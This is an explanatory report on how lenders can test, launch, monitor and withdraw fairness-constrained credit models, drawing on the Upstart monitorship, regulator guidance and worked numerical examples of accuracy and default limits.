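For the range test, the monitor divided past loans into five parts, trained the model on four and measured its error on the fifth, then repeated this until it had tested the model on every part. From the variation in the results, it estimated that the average error could easily be 10 points higher or lower on similar loans. It would accept an alternative model whose average error fell within that range, so Model 2 passed and Model 4 failed.

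For the difference test, Upstart runs both models on the same loans and subtracts one model's error from the other's. It repeats this on at least 15 test sets and checks whether the average difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. The alternative model fails if its error is reliably higher, even by a small amount.

Suppose a baseline model has an AUC of 0.720, with a likely range of 0.710 to 0.730, and an alternative has an AUC of 0.714. On the same loans, the alternative's AUC is lower by 0.006, with a likely range of 0.004 to 0.008. The alternative passes the range test because 0.714 is between 0.710 and 0.730. It fails the difference test because the whole likely range for the difference puts it below the baseline.

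#### What each test gets right

The range test is a way to judge whether a loss of accuracy is big enough to matter in practice. Upstart was willing to use a model whose error might turn out 10 points higher than expected, which makes it harder to argue that an extra 4.8 points would be unacceptable. The monitor compared this to "banding" in employment exams, where courts have let employers treat nearly equal scores as equal because small differences may be measurement error.

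However, two models tested on the same loans share much of that error. If a recession lowered the baseline's AUC to 0.700, it might lower the alternative's to 0.694, and the lender would still lose 0.006 by switching. The range test also permits a larger loss when the measurements are less precise. The monitor estimated that using Upstart's 15 test sets would have narrowed the range from 10 points to about 5, and that Model 2 would only just have passed. Losses can also add up. If a lender accepted a loss of 0.006 at each of five updates, its model's AUC would fall by 0.030, three times what the original range allowed.

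The difference test measures what the lender would lose by switching. But with enough data, a lender using it would reject a model for an AUC loss of 0.0005, which might have no noticeable effect on lending. Developers also tune the baseline to do well on the chosen measure, so an alternative will often score slightly worse. Relman Colfax warned that a lender using such a strict standard would rarely adopt a fairer model, and that its testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its business depends on the most accurate predictions because its funders are highly sensitive to accuracy. It also said its own measures met the same fairness objectives, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024). The monitor did not verify this claim.

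The difference test can also understate uncertainty about the future, because its test sets all come from the same period. In one experiment, the monitor trained a baseline model and a fairer model on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same years, the fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the fairer model did better in two of the five parts of that data. The monitor had used later loans to choose which inputs to remove, so some information from the test period influenced the fairer model. The result is weak evidence that such gaps usually shrink, but it shows that a gap measured in one period may not last.

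A lender could combine the strengths of both tests by measuring the difference directly on loans from several later periods, then comparing its likely range with a limit set beforehand. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test and use it to check that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an existing one. In the invented example, the lender would accept the alternative if the limit were 0.010, because the largest likely loss is 0.008, and reject it if the limit were 0.003. With a limit of 0.005, the result would be unclear and the lender would need more data.

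### Accuracy for Black applicants was not settled

Neither test measures accuracy for Black applicants. The monitor planned to reject any alternative that reduced disparities for one protected group but introduced "meaningful new adverse bias for a different protected class". As worded, this condition protects women or Hispanic applicants from a change meant to help Black applicants, but not Black applicants themselves. The monitor's example, a model that predicts risk less accurately "for different protected class groups", could be read more broadly to include them. The monitor did not check whether Model 2 created new differential validity, because Upstart had already replaced the model that Model 2 was meant to improve.

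Model 2 predicted default as well as the baseline, but this result covers all borrowers together, so it does not show how accurate the model is for minority borrowers. The data also contained only people whom Upstart had already approved. Model 2 would have added about 37 accepted loans for every 1,000, many of them probably to people whom the existing model refused, and the monitor could not observe whether such people would repay.

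Upstart also checks whether its model predicts too many defaults for a protected group relative to the comparison group. This check can reveal a model that unfairly refuses creditworthy Black applicants. It would miss a constrained model that predicts too few defaults and approves people who cannot repay, as well as random errors that cancel out across the group.

### Setting limits before testing

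Before it sees any results, a lender should decide how much loss it will accept. Otherwise it can choose a limit that produces the answer it wants. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes a related problem. US examiners found that car lenders kept any input that seemed to improve accuracy without checking how much it helped, even when it might also predict a protected trait.

The same examiners used free debiasing software to build alternatives to credit card lenders' models. For most of the models, they found an alternative that reduced disparities and had comparable overall accuracy. They told the lenders to record what business need each model served, set benchmarks for meeting it, and document how each alternative affected accuracy. The CFPB did not publish error rates for any racial group.

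These directions no longer reflect federal practice. The CFPB has stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The OCC, which regulates national banks, has also withdrawn its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The Upstart monitor had relied on that guidance for the idea that a lender could replace an input with a "comparably predictive" one.

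The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still supports setting performance thresholds and having independent experts challenge a model. The guidance is not binding and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, so a bank could follow it without measuring errors by race.

A lender needs separate limits for harm to the protected group and for its own losses. Suppose a lender allows accuracy in group B to fall by at most 1 point, and at most a third of newly approved borrowers to default. The second limit follows if a default harms a borrower twice as much as a repaid loan helps. The table applies both limits to the two lenders in the earlier worked example, using the figures for 1,000 applicants in B.

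| | Cutoff of 0.8, also approve the 0.7 band | Cutoff of 0.8, full parity | Cutoff of 0.5, full parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate in B | 40% to 60% | 40% to 80% | 80% to 96% |
| Change in accuracy | +8 points | +8 points | −6.4 points |
| Newly approved who default | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Change in profit | −100 | −400 | −64 |
| Within both limits? | Yes | No | No |

Under these limits, the lender with a cutoff of 0.8 can close half of the approval gap but not all of it. The lender with a cutoff of 0.5 cannot use the constraint, even though that option costs the least profit of any in the table. A limit on lost profit would therefore do little to protect borrowers. The default limit should also apply to each risk band separately, since very safe new borrowers could otherwise offset very risky ones.

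Setting limits costs little but requires judging how badly a default harms borrowers. Lenders already make similar judgements about accuracy. Relman Colfax reported that some accept a fairer model only if it lowers a standard accuracy measure by no more than 5 percent. Several experts told American Banker that lenders would try to game precise limits set by regulators. A lender can also game its own limits, so someone outside the team that built the model should approve the limits.

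### Testing on past loans

The lender should then compare the two models' errors within each group. It should report false approvals and false refusals separately, because a model can reduce one by increasing the other, and give a margin of error for each. The experiment with Upstart's loans is a reason to also test the models on loans made after the training period, and the Federal Reserve's guidance lists this kind of test. For a small group, the lender may need several years of records for enough cases. The margins of error should also allow for mistakes in estimating borrowers' race.

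The most useful cases are those on which the models disagree. In a group with n applicants, suppose that R₁ of the people newly approved by the constrained model would repay and D₁ would default. Of those it newly refuses, R₂ would repay and D₂ would default. Then:

change in accuracy = (R₁ − D₁ − R₂ + D₂) / n

For the lender with a cutoff of 0.5, this is (48 − 112) / 1,000, or −6.4 points. The lender can learn R₂ and D₂ from past loans but, because of selective labels, little about R₁ and D₁. At this stage the lender should calculate the result under optimistic and pessimistic assumptions about the newly approved applicants. If the constrained model fails even under the optimistic assumptions, the lender can reject it without making trial loans.

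The lender should also check for losses within subgroups, since accuracy can rise for a group as a whole while falling for some of its members. For example, if a quarter of group B have thin credit files, a 3-point gain for B could combine a 9-point loss for them with a 7-point gain for everyone else in B. The lender should choose a few subgroups in advance, based on reasons to expect harm, such as thin files or an address unusual for the group. Testing 20 subgroups at the 5 percent significance level would produce about one false alarm on average. If the lender checks only a few, however, it may miss harm in the others.

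The tests should cover the whole process for approving loans, including staff decisions. *No AI Law?* (Metrey, 2025) advises lenders to examine every automated stage, including rules that reject people before the main model scores them. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that, until 2018, underwriters at the student lender Earnest could override its models, with no written policy on when to do so. If staff often override a constrained model, tests of the model alone will not show what happens to applicants.

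Some constraints also involve random choices, which the lender must be able to reproduce if an applicant complains. Narla got different results from otherwise identical runs of Fairlearn's tool for adjusting cutoffs until fixing its random seed, the number that determines its random choices.

### A small controlled launch

To find out how the newly approved applicants would repay, the lender has to lend to some of them. A controlled launch limits how many people this puts at risk:

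1. Run both models on every application.
2. Approve everyone whom the baseline model approves, including people whom the constrained model would refuse.
3. Approve a random sample of the people whom only the constrained model would approve.
4. Refuse the remaining applicants, as the baseline model would have done.

The second step lets the lender see whether the constrained model is right to refuse people the lender currently approves. The third step supplies the missing values of R₁ and D₁. If it samples one in five people, each trial loan counts five times in the formula. The sampling should not depend on race.

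The launch can also show whether the loans help borrowers. Within the same score range, the people the lender randomly approves should, on average, resemble those it refuses, so the lender can estimate the effect of a loan by comparing the two groups' credit records a year or two later. That estimate would replace the score changes that most simulations assume.

The launch has to include enough loans to show whether the default rate is below the lender's limit. Suppose the lender with a cutoff of 0.8 makes 200 trial loans to people in the 0.7 band, and 60 of them default. The default rate is 30 percent, but the likely range for the true rate is about 24 to 36 percent, so the lender cannot be confident that it is below the limit of one third. With 1,000 loans and 300 defaults, the range would be about 27 to 33 percent, and the top of it would be just below the limit.

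Launching in stages reduces the lender's potential loss. If half of the first 200 borrowers defaulted, the true default rate would likely be between 43 and 57 percent, and the lender could stop before making the other 800 loans. At this lender's assumed costs, it would lose 100 units on 200 loans, compared with 500 on all 1,000.

The 300 borrowers who default would be harmed much more than the lender. Monedo approved applicants at random in Spain, so such trials are possible, but most of those borrowers defaulted. A lender can reduce the harm by starting with small loans and the safest of the new applicants, telling borrowers their estimated chance of repaying, and agreeing not to pursue trial borrowers who default. In the EU, it could include only people it judges likely to repay.

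Banking guidance gives some support to limited launches. When a bank has to use a model before fully validating it, the Federal Reserve suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has gone further with its AI Live Testing scheme, the subject of *FS25/5* (2025). The FCA (2026) announced that a second group of firms, including Barclays and the credit bureau Experian, would test AI systems from April until the end of the year. The evaluation of the scheme is due in early 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how well it works.

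### Monitoring after launch

A model that passes its tests at launch can become less accurate as applicants and the economy change. The lender may also replace it, as Upstart did during the monitorship, so a test of one version may soon be poor evidence about the model in use. Upstart now tests for disparate impact before every update. Earnest's settlement with Massachusetts requires regular tests, an internal oversight team, and a way for anyone at the company to report suspected bias without repercussions.

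The lender can keep running the baseline model in the background at little cost and count each month how many applicants only one of the two models would approve. A sudden increase could mean the applicant pool has changed. Missed payments in the first six months can be an early sign of default, though some borrowers miss a payment and then recover. Once enough loans have ended in repayment or default, the lender should repeat the full comparison of errors by group.

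Commercial software can do part of this work. Narla describes an Amazon product that regularly recalculates fairness measures and raises an alert when one moves outside an allowed range. The measures should cover defaults as well as approval rates. The lender also needs to keep approving a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse, or it will gradually lose the ability to measure false refusals.

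Frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If a lender makes 12 independent monthly checks, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it has a 46 percent chance of at least one in a year. It can use a stricter standard for monthly checks and base major decisions on larger quarterly or annual samples, but it will then take longer to notice real harm.

### When to withdraw the model

The lender should also write down its conditions for withdrawal before launch. Once a model is in use, managers may be reluctant to admit that it has failed, and a narrower approval gap can look like success even when defaults are rising. The lender could stop approving a risk band when the likely range for its default rate is entirely above the limit. It could withdraw the whole model when the accuracy loss in the protected group clearly exceeds the limit, or when a subgroup suffers a large loss that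 the lender cannot correct.

A lender also needs a rule for unclear results. It could keep the launch small until it has enough data, and withdraw the model if it has not met the lender's limits by a set date. The lender might then abandon a model that would have helped, particularly if the protected group is small and evidence builds up slowly. Without a deadline, though, it could keep using an unproven model indefinitely.

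A lender that withdraws a constrained model can replace it with a milder version of the constraint instead of the baseline model. The baseline may wrongly refuse many creditworthy minority applicants, and for home loans its disparities could still lead to a disparate impact claim. The lender should therefore test a milder constraint alongside the original. For the lender with a cutoff of 0.8, that could mean approving the 0.7 band but not the 0.5 band. Neither replacement helps people who have already defaulted on loans that only the constrained model would have approved, so the lender should set aside money for debt relief before the launch.
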